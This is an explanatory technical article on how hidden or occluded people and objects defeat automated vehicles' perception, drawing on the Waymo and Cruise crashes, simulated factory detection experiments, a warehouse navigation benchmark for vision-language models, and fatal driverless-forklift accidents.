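These counts depend on how many objects the researchers placed in the simulation. About 65 percent were cars and vans, and only 20 percent were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so most of the hidden objects were probably vehicles. The share of area hidden within 30 m, which doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, is less than 30 percent for an ordinary car and over 70 percent for a truck in a 90-degree turn.

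Sharing sensor data could reveal much of what the truck hides. Xie and colleagues calculated that, in more than 60 percent of cases, the truck's own sensors could see more than 80 percent of the objects hidden from the car. The roadside post could mostly see between 40 and 60 percent of them. They describe these figures as a theoretical upper limit. A real system would also have to recognise the objects and transmit their positions quickly and accurately.

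### Driving as if someone were there

A vehicle can also plan for a person it has no evidence of. The occupancy grid is a natural starting point, because it marks the cells behind an obstacle as unknown instead of free. A simple planner could work as follows:

1. It finds the places near the planned path where the view ends, such as the far end of a pallet stack.
2. It assumes that a person is standing just out of view at each one and starts walking towards the path at a set speed.
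3. It calculates when that person would enter the path and where the vehicle would be by then.
4. It reduces the vehicle's speed until the vehicle could stop in time or would already have passed.

The safe speed depends on how close to the end of the stack the planner assumes the person is. If the worker in the earlier example stood 25 cm past the end instead of 50 cm, the truck would first have a line of sight to them at 0.75 m, and its safe speed would be 1.2 m/s.

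Slowing down to that speed takes time even when nobody is there. Suppose the truck slows from 2.4 to 1.2 m/s at 1 m/s², travels 2 m at the lower speed and accelerates again at the same rate. It loses about 1.4 seconds each time, or about 24 minutes in a shift if it passes 1,000 such places. If a worker steps out at the worst moment once in 100,000 passes, slowing down prevents one collision every 100 shifts and delays the truck by a total of about 40 hours over those shifts.

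Boehning (2014), in *Improving safety and efficiency of AGVs at warehouse black spots*, also complains that AGVs lose time by slowing down at intersections that are usually empty. He proposes monitoring these intersections with fixed sensors. Boehning worked for SICK, which makes such sensors, but the argument holds regardless, because a sensor on the far side of the stack has a direct view of the worker, so the truck no longer has to slow down just in case someone is there.

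In *Pedestrian detection in industrial environments*, Borges, Tews and Haddon (2012) used cameras mounted away from an automated industrial vehicle to track pedestrians in its blind spots and send it warnings. They tested the system with the vehicle driving itself and with a human driver, who saw a flashing light in the cabin.

In *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently*, Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for safe software systems, describes a simulation it ran with Hitachi to estimate the benefit of fixed sensors at a blind corner. An automated forklift and a worker reached the corner at about the same time. The researchers varied the worker's starting distance, so that in some runs the worker would cross ahead of a fast forklift and in others behind a slow one. The sensors acted like a traffic light, letting the forklift cross quickly if nobody was near and otherwise making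 it slow down or stop. Forklifts that could benefit from the sensors crossed in about 30 percent less time on average, with no collisions.

The simulated workers followed programmed paths, so the result is weak evidence about real workers, who may stop, turn back or walk out of a sensor's range. Fixed sensors also add a point of failure, the wireless link. If it drops out, the forklift must not treat missing data as a sign that the corner is empty. The underlying paper, *Safe Interaction of Automated Forklifts and Humans at Blind Corners* (2021), proposes a design that handles such interruptions by reducing the forklift's performance when necessary. The forklift would then presumably approach the corner as slowly as it would without the sensors.

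### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On a city street, always planning for a hidden person to step out would bring traffic almost to a halt. A child running at 3 m/s from between parked cars 1 m from a car's path enters that path in a third of a second. With a delay of 0.2 s and hard braking of 8 m/s², the car can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 4 km/h or less. A driving system therefore has to accept some risk and choose its speed according to how likely hidden people are. They are much more likely than usual near a school at drop-off time.

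On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and a school camera. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, but hit her near its right headlight when she had almost crossed its path from the left. She reported minor injuries.

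Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², these figures imply that the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car.

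Santa Monica police said in a preliminary account that the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

A faster reaction is valuable, but Waymo's comparison appears to assume that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph. A cautious driver might have approached the queue more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children, and whether Waymo's system keeps to posted speed limits around schools.

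The Waymo car braked from 17 to 6 mph before it hit the girl. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a stretch with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Here it fell by 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the Waymo car would probably have stopped just in time, while at the 25 mph limit it would have hit the girl at 19 mph or more.

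The calculation uses Waymo's rounded speeds and assumes that the girl came into view at the same distance, so it can't show whether the car should have been going slower. It does suggest that the car's speed before she appeared mattered at least as much as its quick reaction afterwards. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

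In Santa Monica, another vehicle hid the girl before the collision. In San Francisco, on the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless car hit a pedestrian, and the car's own body then hid her. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. It had been waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal.

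*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent. Times are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
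| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer at 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It comes to a final stop after dragging her about 6 m |

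The pedestrian had been in clear view while crossing. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software recognised her as a pedestrian only now and then, and its tracking became unreliable. The Cruise car finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead, without identifying it.

Cruise (2024) published both reports. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her, and that the car might not have either, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The first conclusion is plausible, since Exponent assumes that people take at least 1.1 seconds to react. The second is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman therefore argues that the car could have avoided the impact if it had responded as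 soon as she landed in its lane.

Occlusion played a larger part in what happened next. When she was close to the car, its body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, and the software miscalculated her position. It classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over instead of staying put. A map error contributed because it meant the software did not register that the car was already in a suitable place to stop.

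She was only partly hidden. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. More training images of people lying partly under vehicles might have helped it recognise them. Remembering that she was there might have been enough by itself, as in Bogdoll and colleagues' proposal to keep a hidden pedestrian in the vehicle's description of the scene. A car that had just hit someone and could not establish where that person was could have stayed in place. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

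Cruise's account to regulators became a separate dispute. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise later said the order was partly based on its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise employees told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that they had played or tried to play the full video for officials. The firm found that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging in words. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead officials, but blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, among other failings.

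NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said the fault could affect a car that had hit someone low on the ground ahead of it, and that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered what the cars did after a collision, which was narrower than the issue NHTSA was investigating. By the time the agency closed the case in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving systems were on public roads.

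## Which obstacles defeated detection in a simulated factory?

A factory is a simpler place to drive than a city street because the lighting is artificial and vehicles move slowly along the same paths every day. *Testing the reliability of monocular obstacle detection methods* (Wenning, Backhaus and colleagues, 2022) tests whether one ordinary camera is enough to avoid obstacles there. The intended use is for new cars to drive themselves from the end of the production line to a car park, which would save the manufacturer a repetitive job. Automated guided vehicles usually rely on laser scanners, which ordinary cars don't have, but a front camera is becoming standard equipment on cars.

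The group, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, built a photorealistic factory hall in Unreal Engine 4, software for making video games. This let them put people in the vehicle's path or fill the hall with smoke without endangering anyone. The software also supplied the correct distance and label for every pixel. A virtual camera, tilted 30 degrees downwards, followed a path around the assembly area and took a picture about every 4 cm. At 60 frames per second, that spacing corresponds to a speed of 2.4 m/s (8.6 km/h). The group used 15,170 images for training and 4,370 for testing.

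### From an image to stop or go

Wenning's group trained two methods that check a ∩-shaped zone extending 2.5 m ahead of the vehicle. The first uses semantic segmentation, in which a network called U-Net labels each pixel as either floor or obstacle, and a further step cleans up the result. The vehicle stops if any obstacle pixel lies in the part of the image that corresponds to the zone.

The second method, monocular depth estimation, predicts a distance for every pixel from a single image. Its network, DenseDepth, uses visual cues learned from examples and outputs distances up to 15 m in steps of about 6 cm. For this method, the zone is a volume that rises from the floor, and the vehicle stops if any point falls inside it.

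Small errors can make the floor appear to rise into this volume, especially where there are shadows or dirt. The group therefore raised the bottom of the volume by a separate tolerance for each pixel. They started with the pixel's largest error in training images without obstacles, then cut it by 80 percent so that the vehicle wouldn't ignore low objects. A largest error of 20 cm, for example, would give a tolerance of 4 cm.

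### Thirty-seven frames

The group compared each decision with the correct one and calculated an F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = correct stops / (correct stops + ½ × (needless stops + misses)).

The score counts a needless stop as heavily as a miss, although only a miss can cause a collision. Wenning and colleagues therefore also counted the longest run of consecutive missed frames. At 4 cm per frame, the vehicle crosses the 2.5 m zone in about 62 frames, so a longer run would mean a crash at full speed. They allowed 1 m for the vehicle to react and brake, which leaves

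(2.5 − 1) / 0.04 = 37.5,

or 37 whole frames in which the vehicle can miss an obstacle and still stop in time.

| Test set | Contents | Segmentation: F1 | Longest run of misses | Depth estimation: F1 | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 objects, such as people, chairs and boxes | 0.97 | 16 | 0.97 | 7 |
| Camouflaged | Six grey objects, including a person and a car with the floor's texture | 0.96 | 8 | 0.98 | 2 |
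| Overhanging | Six objects, such as a forklift with raised cargo | 0.76 | 41 | 0.86 | 29 |
| Novel | Animals, plants and mythical creatures | 0.92 | 26 | 0.93 | 25 |
| Dirty floor | Dirt, tyre marks and three new floor decals, no obstacles | – | – | – | – |
| Visual obstructions | Rain, sparks, light and heavy smoke | 0.81 | 16 | 0.75 | 1 |

Only segmentation exceeded the limit, on the overhanging objects. After 41 missed frames, the vehicle would have 86 cm left but need a metre to stop. If it braked evenly, it would hit the object at about 0.9 m/s. Depth estimation missed 29 frames in the same test set, so the vehicle would stop with about 34 cm to spare.

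The limit of 37 frames applies to an object that enters the zone at its far end. If a worker steps in from the side 1.2 m ahead, the vehicle can safely miss only five frames, so segmentation's runs of 16 missed frames would be dangerous too. The longest run can also understate a problem. Thirty misses, one correct frame and thirty more misses count as a run of 30, but the vehicle hardly slows down unless it keeps braking after the correct frame.

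Isolated detections like this might explain why the longest run of misses in the smoke test set was only 16 frames, well within the limit used by Wenning's group. Yet the group report that segmentation detected a person in thick smoke "far too late" and warn that smoke can cause a crash. That failure is plausible because thick smoke tints the whole scene a grey similar to the floor.

Depth estimation has the lower F1 score in that test set but is the safer method. It mistook thick smoke for a nearby object and stopped, though stopping is reasonable if a factory is filling with smoke. Since it missed very little, its score of 0.75 implies roughly two needless stop frames for every three correct ones.

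### Raised loads and helpful shadows

Segmentation has trouble with raised objects because it gives each pixel a label but no distance. The stopping rule assumes that every object touches the floor, so a raised load seems farther away than it is, as a half-hidden worker can. If the camera is at height H and the lower edge of the load is at height h, the edge appears inside the 2.5 m zone only once its real distance is below 2.5 × (1 − h/H). By then the vehicle has driven 2.5 × h/H metres too far. For a camera 1.55 m above the floor and a load raised by 1 m, this is 1.6 m, or 40 frames, close to the 41 that the group measured. With the group's allowance for braking, the vehicle can't stop in time for any edge higher than 60 percent of the camera's height, here 93 cm. The next section describes a death in a real plant that involved raised forks.

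Both methods overlooked a raised pallet when the forklift carrying it was outside the image. Although depth estimation predicts a distance for the load itself, DenseDepth placed the pallet too far back, where its lower edge appeared to meet the floor.

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, had found a likely reason in MonoDepth, a network trained on street scenes. A network could calculate distance from an object's size,

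distance = focal length × real height / height in the image,

or from the point where the object touches the ground,

distance = focal length × camera height / distance of that point below the horizon in the image.

They pasted cars into road images and changed one cue at a time. Changing only a car's size didn't affect the estimated distance, but when only its position changed, the estimate changed with it, though it was slightly too large. The network was evidently using the point where an object touches the ground, which a raised pallet doesn't have. It only partly corrected for a change in the camera's tilt, so a vehicle that dips forward as it brakes could also misjudge distances.

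A network that judges distance from the point where an object touches the ground can do so for objects it has never seen, but van Dijk and de Croon found that it needs a strong edge at that point. A fridge and a dog that they pasted into street scenes mostly disappeared into the road surface. A dark shadow can supply the missing edge. In the simulated factory, DenseDepth triggered almost perfectly timed stops for a table and the back of a truck, which both had a dark shadow directly underneath, even though the image showed no clear point where the truck touched the floor.

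Shadows also led to correct stops with segmentation, because it labelled them as obstacles. When the vehicle passed under a tree branch in the novel set, both methods stopped it because of shadows and the trunk, but neither detected the branch, so the scores for overhanging objects are probably too high. In a hall with diffuse light, the same load might cast only a faint shadow, and the vehicle would lose the cue that made it stop.

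### Strange objects and new floor markings

The novel objects caused much less trouble than the raised ones. The segmentation network only had to recognise that a mythical creature wasn't floor, whereas a closed-set detector would have needed a label for it. Depth estimation did equally well, perhaps because it had learned edges and other simple cues that many objects share. But segmentation completely missed a running chicken in two frames, and the longest sequences of misses, 25 and 26 frames, left less than half a metre to spare.

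Camouflage affected detection even less. Although the objects had the colour or texture of the floor, their edges or the light falling on them always made some part stand out. Segmentation mistook the dark lower edge of a car for a shadow and had difficulty with a person's flat grey shoes, but it never missed a whole object. Wenning and colleagues conclude that floor-coloured objects are unlikely to cause crashes, though they call for more research on small, flat ones that cast no shadow on themselves.

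These two methods had more trouble detecting a load on a raised fork than an imaginary creature. Raised loads are common in factories, so a developer who looked only for strange objects would have missed the most dangerous failure.

The dirty-floor test exposed a drawback of learning what the floor looks like. Both methods tolerated extra dirt and tyre marks, which the training images had included in milder form, but new floor decals made the vehicle stop. With segmentation, it mostly ignored bright yellow decals and stopped for white ones, while with depth estimation it did the opposite. Yellow tape marked the path during training, which might explain segmentation's result but not depth estimation's. A plant that repainted its floor would have to retrain whichever method it used to keep its vehicles from stopping for the new paint.

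### From the virtual hall to a real one

The experiment covers only one virtual hall, and the overhanging set has only six objects. The group describes its two networks, U-Net (2015) and DenseDepth (2018), as unrepresentative, and both are now old. The results are better evidence of which situations to test than of how often a current system would fail. Other researchers can repeat the tests with newer networks because Wenning released the images with their correct distances and labels in *Visual Object Detection in Factory Environment*.

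The 2022 experiment used no real camera images. Wenning, Adlon and Burggräf, in *Anomaly detection as vision-based obstacle detection for vehicle automation in industrial environment*, partly filled that gap with a small AGV in a factory at the university. They showed their new method only 89 photographs of the empty path, all from one trip. Like PixOOD, it used a pretrained network to turn each image patch into a list of numbers, x. It then measured how far x lay from the average list μ of the normal patches:

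anomaly score = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together, so a deviation counts for less where variation is common. The vehicle stops if the score within a semicircle at the bottom of the image exceeds a threshold.

This method classified all 424 scored test images correctly, including 107 that required a stop. U-Net, even with 15,000 simulated training images, reached an F1 score of 0.85. Both results use the threshold that worked best on the test images, which inflates the scores. The perfect score is also weak evidence of safety. A method that missed 2.8 percent of images that required a stop would still have a 5 percent chance of classifying 107 independent ones correctly, and successive video frames are far from independent. The researchers require less than one failure in a million hours.

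Their labels also leave out the failure that mattered most in the simulation. They labelled an image "stop" only if an obstacle appeared in the semicircle, and excluded images where it appeared only outside. A raised load could be dangerously close to the vehicle but appear above the semicircle, so failing to detect it wouldn't count as a miss.

The doctoral thesis *Kontextabhängig Anomaliedetektion zur visuellen Hinderniserkennung für automatisierte PKW im End-of-Line-Bereich* (Wenning, 2022) reports that anomaly detection also handled lighting changes, dirt and smoke better than the other two methods, and that tests on real images confirmed the simulation results.

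Newer depth networks may do better with raised objects. In *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation*, Finke, Martis and colleagues (2026) further trained a recent one, Depth Anything V2, on warehouse images with measured distances and used it to steer a small robot with four cameras. For comparison, they also ran the robot with a lidar that, like those on many factory robots, measures only one horizontal slice of the surroundings. Such a lidar can miss a raised fork above the slice and a low object beneath it.

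In an 8 by 8 m arena with obstacles of various shapes, the robot reached its goal in 24 of 30 runs with the cameras and 11 of 30 with the lidar. Most of the lidar failures were collisions with low obstacles. The comparison puts the lidar at some disadvantage, because its controller had trained on idealised scans that also showed obstacles outside the slice. But even with better training, the lidar couldn't measure those obstacles. The cameras are an improvement, but the robot still failed in one run out of five with them, at no more than 0.5 m/s and among stationary obstacles. Its distance errors also grew with range.

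### Half a metre from the robot

A forward-facing sensor can also miss what is right beside the vehicle. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly the first half metre around a factory robot, where a dropped tool or a worker's hand may be on the floor. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, found no public dataset for this task, so they photographed 70 items from eight angles in five kinds of lighting and pasted the cut-outs onto pictures of factory floors to make 5,000 synthetic images.

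YOLOv5m, a standard closed-set detector, reached a mean AP of 100 after training on 3,500 of these images, although its recall for individual classes was only 82 to 92 percent. Both figures can be right if the recall applies to a single confidence threshold, since AP also takes lower thresholds into account. But the test images were synthetic too, and if they contained the same cut-outs as the training images, the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would recognise a different wrench or a worn glove.

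The ten classes with published results are bolts, nuts, washers, connectors, wires, screwdrivers, wrenches, markers, zip ties and Allen keys. The paper includes a photograph in which the detector correctly finds a foot, but it gives no recall for hands or feet. This gap is serious because the planned rules let the robot drive over small debris but require it to stop for a person, so the worst error would be to mistake fingers for a marker.

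Shih and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that need no training images. One projects a red laser line onto the floor and raises a warning if a camera detects a gap in it, typically of more than 5 mm. It detected every medium or large object they tried, including body parts, in four orientations. It missed very small or thin objects, such as rubber bands and narrow zip ties, in fewer than 5 percent of trials. The other method calculates an object's height from how far the line shifts in the image, with a typical error of 17.8 mm. It measured a 40 mm aluminium profile as 59 mm, above the 50 mm threshold for a large object. Six of the seven measurements were too high, which tends to cause needless stops rather than collisions.

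Neither laser method can tell a hand from a tool of the same height. But for deciding whether to stop, looking for a gap in the laser line is more convincing than using the trained detector, because the group tested the gap method on body parts. The detector's main advantage is that it could let the robot continue past a harmless bolt.

### Steering through 24 warehouses

*IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these simulations, tests whether a general vision-language model can navigate warehouses with moving forklifts, robots and workers. At each step, the model receives a camera image, its own position, its target's position and a short history. It then chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

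The first version tested nine models in 12 warehouses. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the target most often, in 65 percent of runs, but on average 32 percent of its forward moves resulted in a collision. GPT-4o had a collision rate of only 8 percent but reached the target in 22 percent of runs, so its low collision rate is weak evidence that it navigates well.

The current version tests eleven models on 96 tasks in 24 warehouses and uses a different definition of success. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the target in 57 of the 96 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 49. Across all models, 271 of 1,047 runs succeeded. Many models made good progress and then ran out of steps, so not every failure was dangerous. But in one run, Claude Sonnet 5 kept pushing along a storage rack, and 95 percent of its forward moves were collisions.

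The group also varied what another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, received as input. Memory here means a record of the last five steps.

| Input | Reached the target | Forward moves that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| Camera and memory | 41.7% | 10.5% |
| Map | 45.6% | 56.7% |
| Camera and map | 19.8% | 44.3% |
| Camera, map and memory | 57.3% | 12.6% |

Giving the camera-only model five steps of memory cut its collision rate by more than half. This may be partly because the simulation counts a collision whenever the robot tries to go forward and doesn't move as expected, so a model without memory can keep repeating the same blocked move. The map helped the model find a route, but without a camera the model collided on more than half of its forward moves.

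These warehouses are easier than real ones in that everything stands still while the model chooses its next move. They also lack some of the rarest and most serious situations. Li and colleagues left out injured workers on the floor and workers climbing on or off vehicles, because animating them realistically would have taken too much work. A model that hit nothing in all 24 warehouses would therefore still be untested on a person lying in the aisle.

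## What has gone wrong around driverless vehicles in working plants?

Automated trucks in factories and warehouses usually carry a safety laser scanner, which stops the truck for anything inside a set area. This function isn't learned from training data, so a kneeling worker isn't a corner case for it in Schmidt and colleagues' sense. But the scanner can detect a worker only if some part of their body is in the area it measures. At a bottling plant in Washington State in 2015, a man probably knelt just outside that area, and the truck's forks came down on him.

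### How a protective field works

A safety scanner is a lidar that sends its pulses off a rotating mirror, usually in one horizontal plane. For each angle, the scanner stores the distance within which it should react. Together, these distances outline the protective field, and the truck stops if anything inside it returns a pulse. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of the international safety standard ISO 3691-4, calls such equipment a "virtual bumper" because it works without contact, unlike a pressure-sensitive bumper.

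The field has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance. The truck in the earlier example needed about 2.2 m to stop from 2.4 m/s but would need 0.7 m from 1.2 m/s, so many trucks switch to a shorter field when they slow down. Outside hazard zones, the American standard B56.5 uses a field 0.5 m wider than the vehicle, according to ASTM, a standards organisation. In an aisle narrower than that, the truck would stop for the racking. A truck also has to ignore part of its field when it picks up a pallet, or it would stop for the pallet.

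In experiments that ASTM describes, the scanner's plane ran about 10 cm above the floor. At that height it meets the ankles of someone standing and the trunk of someone lying down. It passes under a table top, a raised fork or the upper body of a worker leaning into the path from the side, and it passes over a hand on the floor. A lower plane would detect more small objects but cause more needless stops. If the truck tips forward by one degree, a beam 10 cm up hits the floor after 5.7 m, and a beam 5 cm up hits it after 2.9 m.

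A scanner also measures only shape. Podkorytova, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Firefly* that it may not distinguish a worker standing still from a bollard of similar size. The truck should stop for both, so this matters less during the approach than after the truck has stopped, when it has to stay put for as long as a person could be in danger.

### Two cylinders in place of a person

Manufacturers test these systems with test pieces that represent people. EN 1525, an older European standard, specified two cylinders. One is 20 cm in diameter and 60 cm long and lies in the vehicle's path. The other is 7 cm in diameter and stands 40 cm high. B56.5 specified the same sizes. ASTM (2022) explains that the cylinders simulate a torso and a standing person's leg, and that a third test piece, a flat plate, represents highly reflective obstacles.

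EN 1525 also limited the force needed to trigger a bumper to 750 newtons on the lying cylinder and 250 on the upright one. ISO 3691-4 has since replaced that standard in Britain, according to BSI's *Industrial trucks* (2020). The ISO standard has its own tests for detecting people, presumably with similar test bodies.

A scan plane 10 cm above the floor cuts through the middle of the lying cylinder and the lower part of the upright one. At 4 m, the upright cylinder spans one degree, so a scanner that measures every half degree hits it about twice. A truck can therefore detect both cylinders without measuring anything higher up. Neither cylinder represents a worker whose feet are outside the path but whose head and arms are in it. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman write in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* that the B56.5 committee has considered adding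 a human-shaped test piece. That would help most if testers also placed it in awkward postures.

Engineers have developed a set of test objects based on features that interrupted driverless vehicles in the past. The set, listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, includes ordinary equipment such as forklift tines, a table, a ladder and racking. It is for performance tests, so a vehicle could meet a safety standard without being tested on all of these objects.

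The definitions leave another gap beneath the forks. ISO defines personnel detection as a system that detects people in the truck's path, and the path as the area that the truck and its load sweep. Forks that come straight down sweep no new floor area. The standard deals with lifting and lowering under load handling, so a truck needs other protection for anyone under the forks.

### A strip of plastic in Washington State

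*Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, 2018) describes the death of a 45-year-old warehouse dock coordinator at a bottling plant on December 9, 2015. He had worked there for about a year. The plant moved pallets of bottled water with driverless forklifts that navigated by laser, using reflectors around the warehouse. When separate safety sensors detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and an alarm sounded until a worker removed the obstacle.

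In its manual, the manufacturer told workers to trigger an emergency stop first, which kept the truck still until someone reset it by hand. Without it, the truck resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

Nobody reported seeing the accident itself, so investigators had to infer the most important steps.

| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| A truck's alarm sounds | Stated as fact |
| The cause is a strip of plastic wrap under the raised forks | Inferred |
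| The man bends or kneels under the forks, outside the sensor field | Inferred ("likely") |
| He removes the plastic without triggering an emergency stop | Inferred |
| The truck resumes because the field is clear | Inferred |
| The forks come down and crush him against the wheel cover | Stated as fact |
| A colleague hears noises over the radio, looks into the warehouse and finds him slumped over the truck | Colleague's account |
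| The truck starts moving again, and the colleague triggers the emergency stop | Colleague's account |

The man died of his injuries in hospital. The department says its data are preliminary and its account is not a final determination of the cause. The inference about the plastic is plausible because long strips of it often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. Other employees said these "stringers" frequently set off the alarms.

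If the investigators are right, the sensor did what its designers intended. The plastic was in the field, so the truck stopped. The man was outside the field, so his position had no effect. The control rule was roughly

truck may move = field is empty AND no emergency stop is active.

Pulling the plastic out met the first condition, and only the emergency stop could have kept the second from being met. The truck started again while he lay across it, much as the Cruise car drove on with a pedestrian underneath. In both cases, the software let the vehicle move because it had detected no obstacle.

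This was a corner case in BSI's sense, a rare combination of conditions, but several of those conditions were common at the plant. Suppose workers clear ten strips a day, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days, and always skip the emergency stop. If this kills someone once in 10,000 times, the plant will average one death every four years. A worker can skip the step hundreds of times without harm, so the step looks unnecessary.

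The department recommended training on the specific hazards of these trucks, with refresher courses and spot checks. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, add that employers should write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. The advice is sensible, but it relies on people following the procedure every time an alarm interrupts their work. The truck already carried signs warning workers not to stand under the raised forks, and state rules require employers to keep workers from doing so.

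Changing the restart rule would rely less on people's memory. ISO 3691-4, first published in 2020, has a section on avoiding automatic restart, but the current edition doesn't apply to trucks built before it was published. Banning all automatic restarts would be impractical, because someone would have to reset the truck each time it stopped for a passer-by. But a worker already had to walk over to the truck to deal with a stuck strip of plastic, and pressing a reset button placed well clear of the forks would have taken only a few more seconds. A truck could restart by itself after a brief interruption, but require the button if the alarm had sounded for longer or the forks were up.

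Another option is to aim a sensor under the forks. Podkorytova and colleagues tested a cheap 64-pixel heat sensor combined with a laser rangefinder, which might suit this purpose. On the floor of an operating factory, it detected a standing person with an F1 score of 0.868. Its performance collapsed beyond 5 m in cluttered surroundings, but the space under a fork is much closer than that. The published results are for standing people, however, so someone would have to test it on a kneeling person, and a warm motor nearby could interfere with it.

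### A worker against the racking in Illinois

Three years earlier, a driverless truck killed a worker who oversaw the automated vehicles at a Kraft Foods warehouse in Granite City, Illinois. MH&L, a trade magazine for materials handling, reported that he was found pinned between a laser-guided vehicle and a metal rack.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, opened an inspection the same day. Its media director told the magazine, "We have not had this type of event before," but he found three earlier citations over automated vehicles, one in North Carolina and two at a site in New York in 2001. MH&L's *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012), the August 20 follow-up, still gave no cause for the event.

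FastDOL's *Establishment profile*, which republishes government inspection data, lists a fatality inspection at a Kraft site on August 7, 2012, with one serious violation and an initial penalty of $7,000. That day was a Tuesday, so this is probably the same case. It isn't clear from the listing how the man came to be between the truck and the rack. A field that covers only the direction of travel could miss a person at the truck's side, but he may have been doing maintenance or stepped in too late for the truck to stop.

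In the passages that MH&L quotes, B56.5 requires the truck to stop before it hits an obstruction that it senses ahead in its main direction of travel. The standard makes an exception if a pedestrian steps into the path "at the last instant", inside the stopping distance. The truck physically cannot stop in time, as with the worker who steps out from behind a pallet stack. ASTM's experiments therefore moved a test piece into the path of a moving vehicle at short range and compared the distance left with the distance needed to stop.

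A member of the Industrial Truck Association, a trade group, told MH&L that a truck should stay still even if someone disconnects its optical sensors for maintenance. Under B56.5, a design is fail-safe if no single failure can make it unsafe. That rule works well for broken parts, but it wouldn't have covered the Washington accident because, according to the investigators' reconstruction, no part of the truck had failed.

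### Deaths without a code

Accidents like these are hard to count. Schoonover and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), point out that injury records lack standard codes for robot-related cases and details of how the accidents happened. Rare events are therefore missing from both the statistics and the training data, leaving developers few real examples to test against.

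Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, worked around the missing codes by searching the written descriptions in a national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "AGV". The search found 41 confirmed deaths, seven of them involving mobile robots. It would have missed a driverless truck recorded only as a forklift, and Layne considers the total a likely undercount. Yet an earlier NIOSH count found 61 deaths in the same census over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center*. The total evidently depends heavily on how the search is done and what counts as a robot.

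The descriptions show a pattern that fits the Washington case. Of the 41 deaths, 24 happened during maintenance. The type of maintenance is recorded for 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A safety test that only involves driving a truck towards a cylinder wouldn't cover any of these situations.

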